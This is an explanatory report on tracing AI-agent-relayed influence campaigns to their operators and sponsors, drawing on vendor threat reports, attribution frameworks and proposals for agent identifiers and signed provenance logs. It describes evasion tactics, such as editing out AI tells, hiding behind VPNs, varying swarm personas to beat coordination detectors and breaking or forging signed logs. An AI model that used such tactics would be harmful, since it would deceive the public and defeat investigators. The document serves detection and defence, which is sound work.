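# Attributing influence campaigns to their originators when messages pass through AI agents

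## What it means to attribute an influence campaign run through AI agents

An influence campaign is a coordinated effort to shape what people or AI agents believe while hiding its origin, sponsorship or coordination. Governments, political movements and firms for hire run such campaigns. Attributing a campaign means naming who or what is behind it, with a stated degree of confidence. Investigators usually trace a message to the account that posted it, and then trace the account to a person or an office. Language models make this harder because the message a reader sees may have passed through several programs, each of which rewrote it.

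The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026) detected 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media* (Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 percent of the analysed incidents from that year involved generative AI.

### The parties, and an example

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so that it can read, post and send messages by itself. A relay is an agent that receives a message and passes it on, and it may summarise, translate or rewrite the message first. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and holds the accounts it uses. The developer trains the model, and the vendor hosts it and logs customers' calls to it. One company is often both, as Anthropic is for its model Claude. Anyone can download an open-weight model's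 parameters and run it themselves, so it needs no vendor. The sponsor commissions or directs the campaign and may be someone other than the operator.

Suppose a sponsor pays a marketing firm to spread a false story, say that a town's tap water is making children ill. The firm uses its account on a hosted model to generate the story, and agent A, which the firm runs, posts it. Agent B summarises A's post, agent C translates the summary, and agent D retells the translation in the voice of a local resident. The reader sees only D's version. B, C and D may also belong to the firm, or they may be strangers' agents that repeat whatever is circulating. Neither the reader nor, at first, an investigator can tell which.

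Much of the tap-water example has a real counterpart. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency, LKM Company, that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The agency's pipeline rewrote genuine news stories in opposite political directions for different audiences, and more than 250 fake commenting accounts on X amplified the results. Anthropic traced the network to the agency. Some signals pointed to one or more customers with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government directed the work. The agency did its rewriting in house, on one vendor's model. Attribution is harder in the tap-water example because the rewriting happens along a chain of agents that may have different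 operators and vendors.

### Four questions that look like one

"Who is behind this?" can mean at least four things when an investigator asks it about D's post:

1. Which model wrote the text?
2. Which agent first sent it?
3. Which operator ran that agent?
4. Who commissioned it?

The answers in the example are the hosted model, agent A, the marketing firm and the sponsor. Even the first is ambiguous, because the hosted model wrote the original story but whatever model runs D wrote the words on the reader's screen. An investigator could therefore identify D's model correctly and still learn nothing about the firm's model.

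Older work on computer intrusions drew a similar distinction. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separated attribution to a machine, to the human who pressed the keys and to the party ultimately responsible, and held that knowing one does not necessarily reveal the next. In Lin's imagined case, an attack on a US Defense Department computer comes from the machine of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas, which a man in Greece has taken over. The man is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of the group recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about activity at the facility the man then attacked, though neither of them mentioned hacking.

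Here too, answering one of the four questions doesn't answer the next. A popular hosted model has many customers, so identifying the model rules out almost none of them. Identifying the account doesn't establish who the operator is either. In one criminal case that Anthropic describes, attackers stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks against other targets, so the account they used belonged to a victim. In a case in Kenya, Anthropic tied batches of exactly 50 political tweets to a single actor but still does not know that actor's real-world identity.

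In these cases, attribution fails most visibly at the step from operator to sponsor. One man in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news that uniformly favoured the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded him. Benefiting from a campaign does not show that a party sponsored it, because a volunteer could produce the same output. Hired firms make sponsors even harder to identify, since their clients can plausibly deny involvement.

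Part of the fourth question would also remain unsettled even if all the facts were known. In Lin's story, one can make a plausible case against Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and choosing among them takes a legal and political judgment about what counts as responsibility. That judgment is easy when a sponsor signs a contract for a smear, but harder when a politician complains about a rival within earshot of a marketing firm.

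An investigator can take these questions in any order. A leaked invoice could identify the sponsor of the tap-water story even if nobody ever finds out which model wrote it.

### Linking comes before naming

Investigators often first reach a weaker but useful result called linking, which means showing that several messages, sessions or accounts belong to one campaign without showing whose it is. Lin illustrates this with fingerprints and typing rhythms. If the same pattern appears in two intrusions, investigators can conclude only that the same person carried out both, unless a database ties the pattern to a known individual.

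Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has built this into its procedure for tracking hackers. Its analysts begin with an "activity cluster", normally two or more events that share something such as a file, a technique or a target. They don't need to know who is responsible, but they must write down why the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. If they become confident that a single actor is at work, usually after at least six months of observation, the cluster becomes a temporary group. The team declares a named actor only when it has strong evidence from several reliable sources, covering the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims.

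Investigators can make the same kind of progress with influence campaigns. The research group OpenMinds, whose data Tseng and colleagues used, studied comments on 88 Moldovan Telegram channels around the 2025 election. It looked for very high volume, regular timing, repetitive posting and coordinated activity across channels, then checked the suspected accounts by hand. In the final data, 584 of the 30,297 accounts were bots, which had written 14.5 percent of the comments. Those signals are good grounds for treating the accounts as automated or coordinated, but none identifies an operator.

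The gap also appears in the aggregate figures. The EEAS attributed 29 percent of the 2025 incidents to Russia and 6 percent to China. It left the other 65 percent unattributed, even though they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese infrastructure.

Linking may be enough for some purposes. A platform can remove a network once it knows which accounts belong to it, even if it doesn't know who paid, but a court or a foreign ministry needs the originator's name.

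### Kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence come up throughout the debate, and each bears on some of the four questions more than on others.

| Evidence | What it might be in the example | What it mainly helps with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Wording and style of D's post, compared with B's and A's | Which model wrote it; linking |
| Behaviour | When the accounts post, what they pick up, how they react | Linking; sometimes the agent |
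| Infrastructure | Domains, servers and phone numbers behind the accounts | The operator; linking |
| Vendor records | Prompts and outputs logged under the firm's account | The sending account; the operator |
| Identity credentials | A checkable identifier that A carries, if it has one | The operator |

No row directly identifies the sponsor. Evidence about sponsors tends to come from contracts, payments and insiders, although people sometimes type such evidence into a model. Iranian operators in Anthropic's report hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude. Another operator gave the model a standing instruction file that named senior United Arab Emirates officials as the intended recipients of the work.

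A vendor also sees only part of a campaign. Anthropic may see one while the people behind it are still planning it, but once the material goes live, Anthropic can no longer observe it directly and depends on public reporting and data from other companies. In the example, the vendor that hosts the firm's account could read the original story in its logs but have no record of what B, C and D did to it, if those agents run elsewhere.

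### Layers and degrees of confidence

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divided attribution into three layers of work and argued against treating it as a puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. At the tactical layer, investigators study how the incident happened in technical detail. In the tap-water story, they would reconstruct the path from A to D. At the operational layer, they study the incident's overall design and the attacker's profile. Here they would ask whether A and a few dozen similar accounts form one campaign, and what sort of organization could run it. At the strategic layer, they ask who was responsible and why, which in this case means asking who wanted the town frightened.

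Uncertainty tends to grow at the higher layers of attribution. A forensic question can have a concrete answer, while a question about motive calls for competing hypotheses and a good deal of judgment. Rid and Buchanan add that detail at one layer does not carry over to another, so extensive technical findings may not help settle who was responsible. A wider range of sources, such as intercepted calls between the people who ordered an operation, helps at the upper layers. This is one reason they think states with strong intelligence agencies are better at attribution than even very capable companies. They write that "attribution is what states make of it", meaning that its quality depends on the time, skill and political capital a government decides to commit.

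A report should give a separate confidence for each answer because the uncertainties compound. If an investigator works through the four questions in order and is 90 percent sure of each answer, given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all four are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. Naming the sponsor with "90 percent confidence" would badly overstate the certainty, unless independent evidence pointed to the sponsor directly.

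Rid and Buchanan recommend the practice of intelligence analysts, who use a fixed set of terms for probability and distinguish fact from judgment. Unit 42 also grades each piece of evidence, with a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a separate number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information, so that a doubtful claim isn't rated as credible just because its source is reliable. The team grades its own monitoring data A by default and lowers the grade if someone may have tampered with the logs.

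Anthropic's report grades its conclusions similarly. It links the campaign with the instruction file to UAE officials with high confidence. It assigns only low confidence to the conclusion that an actor who tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than the service itself. For the tap-water story, a finding might express high confidence that A and thirty other accounts belong together, moderate confidence that the marketing firm runs them, and low confidence about who the client is. It would also have to include an assessment of how easily someone could have planted the evidence to frame the firm (a false flag).

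### What agents change

Chains of intermediaries are older than language models. Clark and Landau (2010), in *The problem isn't attribution*, argued that attention should go to attacks in which machine A takes over machine B, which takes over machine C, and noted that tracing them involves several legal jurisdictions. An AI agent that relays a message, by contrast, does not have to break into anything or keep a connection open to the agent before it. It reads a public post and writes a new one, which need not contain anything that links it to the first.

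*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what else changes. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that has persistent identities and memory, pursues shared objectives while varying tone and content, adapts in real time to how people and platforms respond, needs little human oversight and can work across platforms. This has two consequences for attribution.

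AI agents can make it harder to link accounts to a single campaign. Detectors of coordinated accounts generally look for behaviour too similar to be independent. Agents with varied personas, local slang and irregular posting times remove much of that similarity, and each can adapt its message to the community it has joined. Working hours also become less useful as a clue to an operator's location, because agents can run at any time. Rid and Buchanan recount a US indictment of five Chinese officers whose servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, in line with office hours in Shanghai.

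The second concerns the operator. Schroeder and colleagues see the line between command and emergent "hive" behaviour blurring in a swarm that adapts locally and synchronises only occasionally with a central node. An investigator may therefore find that nobody gave an order for D's post.

Part of this is projection, as the paper acknowledges, and the cases Anthropic published in September 2026 are mixed. LKM's network revealed its coordination in a familiar way, by publishing nearly identical articles on its sites within three minutes of each other. The Bangladeshi operation clearly had an author, although it ran with minimal oversight once it was set up. The case closest to the blurred picture is a campaign that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. Its members used a shared agent platform with long-term memory files, so the agent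 could keep producing material without a user directing each session. The accounts had no common infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. Anthropic thought central tasking likely but could not verify how much central control there was. Coordination had moved partly into files shared between workspaces, where it is harder to see from outside. But people were still responsible for the operation, which had a committee that approved content and at least four people who worked for the movement's official media.

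### Five views on where the evidence should come from

There are five competing views on how to fill the gaps between the reader's screen and the sponsor. The first is that ordinary investigation, which follows infrastructure, money and human mistakes, can already find the originator. The second is that agents should carry identifiers that tie them to a responsible party, and keep signed records of what they receive and send. The third is that the text itself should contain the evidence in the form of a watermark, which is a statistical pattern that a detector with the right key can find. The fourth is that vendors already have what investigators need in their logs, and should search them on request. The fifth is that a campaign's patterns of behaviour will reveal its source even after other agents have changed every word.

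## The view that ordinary investigation can find the originator

People still run influence campaigns, even when AI agents do most of the writing. They register websites, rent servers, pay staff and report to a boss. This work leaves traces, and rewriting a message removes none of them. An investigator who puts enough of these traces together may be able to name the operator.

The best argument for this view is that several teams already find originators this way, including the threat-intelligence staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, and Viginum, the French government's watchdog on election interference. A single clue rarely settles a case. Two websites may share a server because both chose the same cheap hosting company, and a post with Russian phrasing may come from an emigrant in Berlin. A case becomes convincing when investigators find several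 traces that would each need a separate innocent explanation.

### Accounts that act together

The search often begins with behaviour that independent people would be unlikely to produce. In the case of LKM, the French advertising agency, it began with articles published almost simultaneously on September 11, 2025. Anthropic also compared creation dates and found that most of the network's fake X accounts dated from June and July 2025, when the websites appeared. Real readers of 70 unrelated local papers would not all have joined X in the same two months.

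Shared content is a weaker sign, because anyone can copy a picture. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers Chinese campaigns against American data centres and against OpenAI itself, which some accounts falsely accused of losing users' data. One X account involved had also posted images of the Philippine president that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had shared. OpenAI judged that this overlap was not enough to prove the two operations were connected. Because OpenAI was itself a target and might have preferred to report a larger operation, its restraint makes this judgement more credible.

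### Servers, registrations and locations

Once investigators have a set of linked accounts or sites, they check who created them, when, and from where. LKM registered its domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran all the sites behind a single deployment, roughly one installation of the software that served them. The deployment's identifier tied about 70 apparently independent newsrooms to one operator account, and Anthropic published it so that other companies could act on it. Anthropic says it traced the operation to LKM, but it doesn't explain how it got from the operator account to the company's name. Outsiders can therefore check that the sites are linked more easily than they can check that LKM was behind them.

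Social media platforms publish some location data too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. On October 14 and 15, 2025, its operators set up six Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. Facebook showed that the administrators of four of them were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) recounts another case, in which Instagram's own information placed the account of a supposed American freelance writer, Ervin B. Hoskins, in Iran. Such data can disprove a cover story, but it gives investigators only a country and not the operator's name.

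Investigators outside the AI companies have traced an influence campaign as far as a company. Before the French municipal elections of March 2026, an online smear campaign targeted three mayoral candidates of the hard-left party France Unbowed. Marc-Antoine Brillant, the chief of Viginum, said that technical work had led his agency to BlackCore, an Israeli firm. Stargardter (2026) reports in *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* that Viginum then recognised the same methods in Angola, Togo, the Scottish elections and New York's 2025 municipal election. BlackCore took down its online presence after Reuters sent it questions and has not answered repeated requests for comment.

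The Citizen Lab investigated BlackCore through the firm's digital infrastructure. Its report, *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026), identifies a BlackCore training programme for government employees in Angola, which included launching an influence operation under supervision. It also describes how the firm builds fake profiles and reports results to clients. This kind of work doesn't depend on whether a person or an agent wrote the posts. The case also shows that once investigators know how a firm operates, they can look for the same habits in other countries.

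### Matching a model's output to published posts

Vendors, unlike outsiders, have a record of what their model generated, for which account and when, so they can search the internet for the same words. If a later post matches a generated text exactly, the account that requested the text is very probably part of the chain that produced the post.

OpenAI's "Fish Food" case is a good example of ordinary investigation finding the originator. OpenAI linked several ChatGPT accounts to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user had asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Four Telegram accounts posted texts from a different batch. None of the accounts that posted the user's English comments declared any connection to Rybar.

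Each account posted a different item from a batch that only the ChatGPT user had seen, which points to a common supplier. If strangers had simply copied Rybar's posts, one would expect several accounts to repeat the same public message. But OpenAI could not confirm how the texts reached the accounts. Some accounts also posted material that OpenAI's models had not written, so they may have had other suppliers, or their owners may have written some posts themselves.

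Anthropic made similar matches for Russian state media. A post on Sputnik Africa's X account was identical to a text that Claude had generated, and Anthropic found another match on a Sputnik Moldova Telegram channel, where the post had about 2,000 views. Matches like these establish that a particular text came from the model, but Anthropic says it cannot determine how much of the outlets' output did.

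The match can survive light editing. In the Rudnev campaign, someone removed the em-dashes from an article before publication, presumably to make it look less like AI writing, and OpenAI still recognised it. A Ghanaian news site published an article from a different operation with the em-dashes cut so carelessly that the text was garbled.

Output matching is harder when agents relay a message. In the tap-water example, the vendor could match agent A's post because A published what the hosted model wrote. A search for that wording would miss D's post, which retells a translation of a summary. Output matching therefore works best near the start of a chain, and an investigator who has only D's post must first trace it back to A. LKM's in-house rewriting did not pose this problem, because Anthropic could see the text both before and after it was rewritten.

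### What operators type into the model

Some of the most direct evidence comes from the operators themselves. They use the model as an office assistant as well as a writer, and office work is full of names. Anthropic identified three Iranian institutions in this way:

- the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which belongs to the Ministry of Culture and Islamic Guidance;
- the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room out of a seminary in Mashhad;
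- the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

These users hid their internet addresses with VPNs, but they named their employers in conversation and worked on documents with those institutions' branding in the footer. Anthropic checked the individuals against public sources. In the Bina case, it combined those sources with technical data from the account, which led it to a director-level official.

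Operators' reports to their superiors are even more useful for finding the originator. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that the company named "Dark Clark". Its operators used ChatGPT mostly to write up their work for unnamed superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. The campaign ran a think tank called the Social Research Center, whose supposed head, Mia Clark, did not exist. Its local staff were real people who apparently did not know whom they worked for.

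The think tank's website could not show whether the operators controlled the centre, worked for it or merely watched it. The reports included discussion of salaries, hiring and dismissals, and OpenAI concluded from this that the operators probably controlled the centre, according to *OpenAI*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that these "Russian underlings" had used AI as a shortcut and that it helped to get them caught.

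An operator's prompts can even expose work done on other companies' models. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found one of the hashtags listed in the report on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, next to memes on the report's themes. Its own models did not appear to have produced any of those posts, so output matching would have found nothing.

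Operators also have reasons to exaggerate. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Dark Clark team asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that it could take credit for, even where it had played no part. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* says that internal reports in an Iranian campaign, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", used misleading calculations to inflate the results. A status report is therefore better evidence of a chain of command than of what the campaign achieved. An operator who expects the vendor to read the conversation could also deliberately name the wrong employer, so investigators need evidence from outside it.

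### Checking against outside sources

Newspapers carried some of the outside evidence for the claims about Dark Clark's effects. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet had reported one such event. A Polish news story followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded to it.

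The International Burke Institute case shows how investigators can start with a few promotional posts and expand their inquiry. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) begins with ChatGPT accounts whose users prompted in Russian, connected through VPNs and asked the model to hide any sign that they were Russian. Their posts advertised the institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the institute's website, so the investigators examined them as any outsider could. They found that 34 of the 36 articles they sampled were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration policy, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

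Another article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. A German or English writer would be unlikely to use the phrase, but a machine translation from a Slavic original could easily produce it. The slip alone would suggest only a Slavic-speaking author, but it is stronger evidence here because it matches what OpenAI saw in the accounts.

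Investigators also pass leads to one another. OpenAI began looking into "No Bell", a pro-Russian campaign in Africa, after a lead from Meta. Anthropic found its Kenyan operator through a tip from OpenAI. When OpenAI banned accounts belonging to an Iranian operation in 2024, it had help from Microsoft's published findings, as it acknowledges in *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024). Sharing leads partly makes up for each vendor seeing only its own customers. Operators do spread their work across vendors. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a returning Russian campaign that used other companies' tools to make its videos.

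Agreement between two sources is weaker evidence than it seems if one led to the other. Anthropic removed a Russian-speaking operator who supplied pro-Russian material to a radio station in Bangui, in the Central African Republic. It linked him to Politology, an influence branch of the Wagner mercenary group that analysts believe Russia's foreign intelligence service now controls. The investigation started with a tip from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, and Anthropic says their reporting also independently confirmed who was involved. That confirmation is good evidence, but it came from the same people who provided the tip.

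The Chinese case has a clearer example. In 2023, Meta attributed Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts, to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI's user, whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement on other grounds, described a website that published dissidents' personal details and said it was called "pro-Japan exhibition hall". Those words form the logo of a site that OpenAI had tied to Spamouflage in May 2024. Meta's attribution and the user's account came from different companies' data, and both pointed to a link between Spamouflage and Chinese law enforcement.

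### Where the attributions stopped

Most of these investigations answered some of the four questions from the first section and left others open.

| Case | Investigator | What it established | What it could not establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LKM | Anthropic | A French advertising agency ran the network | Which customers commissioned the content |
| BlackCore | Viginum | An Israeli firm ran the French smear campaign | Who, if anyone, commissioned it |
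| Bogus Bylines | OpenAI | The accounts came from Iran and looked like a commercial campaign for hire | Which firm ran it, and for whom |
| Dark Clark | OpenAI | Russian operators probably controlled the think tank | Which Russian body they answered to |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI | Accounts very likely in Russia promoted the institute | How they relate to a few real people in Israel who may represent it |

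The Dark Clark operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. This suggests a link, but OpenAI was right not to treat it as an identification, because people also look up rivals and predecessors.

When investigators have traced a campaign to a state body, that body had usually run the campaign itself, as the Iranian propaganda offices did. Hired firms, by contrast, give clients deniability as well as campaigns they could not have built themselves, a trade Anthropic calls "influence-as-a-service". One firm, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri of Istanbul, sold access to a platform that managed about a thousand fake X accounts aimed at Malaysia. A dashboard setting determined how many artificial views each target should receive. The company also pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got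 one.

The methods above are good at finding firms like this, because the firm runs the accounts and servers. The client need not touch either, and the firm need not type the client's name into a model. The political content of the messages is weak evidence of who the client is. LKM took different sides for different customers, and its 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo typically supported that country's government, but this doesn't show who paid for them. Finding the client may take powers that companies and researchers lack. France asked Israel to help find out who was behind the BlackCore campaign, and Israel's embassy said it was waiting for details from the French investigation before conducting its own.

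Published cases also overstate how often the method succeeds, because companies write up the operations they found and could say something about, and readers don't know how many they missed. By comparison, the EEAS left most of the incidents it detected in 2025 unattributed.

### Whether the work can keep up

A sceptic can accept all of these attributions and still doubt that ordinary investigation can keep up. Each required skilled people to read conversations, compare registrations and search for matching posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts just over 40 networks disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month, including scams. One man in Bangladesh could use a script to produce at least 1,500 false headlines. Investigations can also be slow. The Bogus Bylines operators published almost 100 articles under seven invented names,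 the first of them in July 2025, about 15 months before OpenAI exposed the campaign.

The teams reply that AI speeds up their work as well. In 2024 OpenAI described generative AI as a "force multiplier" against influence operations and said it was using its own models to detect abuse. Anthropic turns what it learns from each case into automated detection, so an operator who returns with the same habits should be easier to catch. Neither company says how much time these systems save or how many innocent customers they flag. AI also helps more with linking posts than with attributing them, because software can compare millions of posts for common patterns but can't infer the name of LKM's client from records that don't contain it.

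Automation can also leave more evidence. The Bangladeshi script requested exactly 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts each time. LKM's prompts all specified the same file format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. Running 70 sites as one system saves an operator a lot of labour, but one identifier can expose all 70. Investigators would lose some of this advantage if operators let agents vary their routines and set up separate infrastructure for each site, as in the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warn about.

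Investigators also don't have to identify the originator of every campaign. They grade campaigns on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far material spreads beyond its own accounts, and many score low. LKM was in Category Two, with no sign that its material had spread beyond its own network. Of the six matched Fish Food tweets, one had more than 150,000 views and another had 57, a difference that corresponded to the accounts' follower counts. A team short of time could start with the accounts that people read, though it would still sometimes be late. Dark Clark was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted, and by the time the company banned the accounts, the campaign's forgeries had already drawn official denials in Latin America.

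## The view that agents should carry identifiers and keep signed records

Investigators usually rely on evidence that operators leave by accident. Some researchers want agents to carry identifying evidence from the start, so that whoever receives a message can check which agent sent it and who is responsible for that agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to licensing cars. Drivers can stay anonymous to others on the road, but a registry links each licence plate to a driver.

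On this view, agents need identifiers because existing accounts and access keys identify a user to only one service at a time. An agent that works across five platforms looks like five unrelated customers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to run a personalised influence campaign. The agent creates many others, each of which tries to influence one person. If each of these agents carries a link to the identifier of the agent that created it, an investigator who finds one can trace it back to the first.

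Unlike output matching, identifiers also don't depend on wording, so a record of who passed what to whom can survive any amount of rewriting, as long as each agent adds its own step. Such a record could also clear people who weren't involved in a campaign. If B, C and D in the tap-water example belong to strangers who repeated a story they had read, their records would show where they got it.

The 2024 paper discusses a case of AI-run scam calls in which the telephone company records each agent's identifier. Police could also trace the calls through internet addresses, though that might take warrants and more effort. Chan and colleagues conclude that identifiers would help investigators work faster here, but might not let them solve a case they otherwise couldn't.

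### What an identifier contains and who issues it

An agent identifier is a unique string with information attached. The 2024 paper suggests a string in two parts, one for the AI system and one for the "instance", which is roughly a single chat session or running agent. The second part matters because thousands of customers may use the same model for different purposes. The attached information could include the system's documentation, a list of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created this one or that it created.

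*AICID* (2026) describes a small working version, a registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record contains an identifier, the agent's name and type, the base model and its version, the human operator, and the works the agent contributed to. A truthful record like this for agent A would identify the agent, its model and its operator, but not the sponsor.

The vendor is the obvious party to issue identifiers, since it can generate one whenever a customer starts an agent. The 2024 paper suggests that people who run models themselves could get identifiers from an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites.

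Anyone who relies on an identifier needs to know that nobody altered it in transit, that the stated issuer issued it, and that it belongs to this agent. Encryption and digital signatures can establish all three, but they can't show that the issuer is trustworthy. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them at all. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A careless issuer of agent identifiers could attract influence firms in the same way, because they have more reason than most to want to look respectable.

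### How a delegation credential links the agent to its operator

An identifier on its own only distinguishes one agent from another. A delegation credential adds proof that a particular person authorised the agent to act. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build one out of OpenID Connect, an existing login protocol. Their design uses three signed pieces of data, called tokens:

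1. The user's ID token describes the human user. An identity provider, the service that checks the user's login, signs it.
2. The agent-ID token describes the agent. It contains the agent's identifier and possibly its capabilities and limits.
3. The delegation token authorises the agent to act for the user, who signs it. It refers to the other two tokens, sets an expiry date, and can restrict what the agent may do.

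The delegation token can refer to the other tokens by their hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different string. So nobody can swap in a different user or agent without causing a detectable mismatch.

In the tap-water example, an employee of the marketing firm would log in, register agent A with the identity provider, and sign a delegation token that lets A post until the end of the month. The social media platform would check the signatures and the expiry date before accepting A's posts. An investigator with access to the platform's records could then trace a post to A, A to the token, and the token to the employee.

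How much this helps the investigator depends on how well the identity provider checked the employee's identity. South and colleagues would accept anything from an email account to a much stronger digital identity, and an email account may lead only to another email address. A trusted intermediary could keep the person's name private and release it on a proper request, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations, although this would still reduce privacy and anonymity.

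### A signed log of the tap-water story

Credentials identify the agents, but an investigator also needs to know how the story travelled between them. The 2024 paper suggests linking signed records cryptographically over long interactions. Applied to the example, this would give a log with four entries:

| Agent | What it received | What it sent | Link to the previous entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
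| A | Nothing recorded | Hash of the original story | None |
| B | Hash of the original story | Hash of the summary | Hash of A's entry |
| C | Hash of the summary | Hash of the translation | Hash of B's entry |
| D | Hash of the translation | Hash of the local resident's version | Hash of C's entry |

Each agent that handles the message records its identifier and the time, then signs the record with a private key that only it should hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The records can travel with the message or be kept in a log that investigators can consult.

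An investigator who has only D's post would work backwards:

1. Calculate the hash of the post and find the entry that lists it as output. Check D's signature on that entry.
2. Read the link to the previous entry and obtain C's entry. Check that its hash matches the link and that C's signature is valid.
3. Do the same for B and then for A.
4. A's entry has no link to anything earlier, so use A's delegation token to find the operator.

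Now suppose that C reads B's summary on a public page, translates it, and records no source. D's entry still leads to C, and C's signature is valid, but the trail ends there, so C looks like the originator. If C's owner has no connection to the campaign, the investigator could wrongly accuse them based on a log whose signatures are all valid.

The damage is smaller if C records the hash of the text it read. The investigator can then look for an agent that signed an output with the same hash, and reconnect C to B. This works only if C read the exact text that B sent, since changing a single comma produces a different hash. Without a matching hash, the investigator has to compare the meaning or style of the texts, which the log doesn't help with.

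Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a vendor can link an agent to its predecessor when the customer uses the vendor's "reload" function, but not when the customer copies the text into a new session by hand. The vendor could look for similar inputs from the same customer, but they consider this invasive and perhaps suitable only where the stakes are high.

### What the log proves

An intact chain shows that someone with A's key signed A's entry and that nobody has changed the entry since B recorded its hash. It also shows that A's entry existed before B's, because B could not have included the hash of an entry that didn't exist yet. The clock times are weaker evidence, since each agent reports its own.

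Signed records don't make the story true, since A can sign a false claim about tap water. They also don't prove that the log is complete. "Nothing recorded" in A's first entry means only that A recorded nothing, and the firm may have pasted in a draft from its client. The client's name and payment appear in the records only if someone chose to put them there.

If one firm runs the whole chain, it holds all four keys, so it could write a false history from the start, or later replace the real one and sign it again. An outsider who had kept a copy of the original hashes could expose the replacement, but not a history that was false from the start. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the industry, as an open question, how to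 make agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way.

### Where the standards stand

Engineers are already standardising something close to the platform's check on agent A. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an agent can sign its requests to websites. The agent includes a web address where its public keys are available, and the website fetches the keys and checks the signature. The website can then recognise, limit or block that address. The September 2026 version is a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft expires in March 2027.

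This would help less with attribution than it might seem. A valid signature proves that someone holding a key from that address signed the request, but not who operates the agent or whether it is benign. An operator can abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this, because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

The signature doesn't cover the body of a request unless the agent adds a hash of the body, so a signed request from D could prove that D contacted the platform without proving what D posted. The draft lets an intermediary countersign an earlier signature, but only if the intermediary hasn't changed anything that signature covers. An agent that rewrites the covered text would need a separate record, like the entries in the table above.

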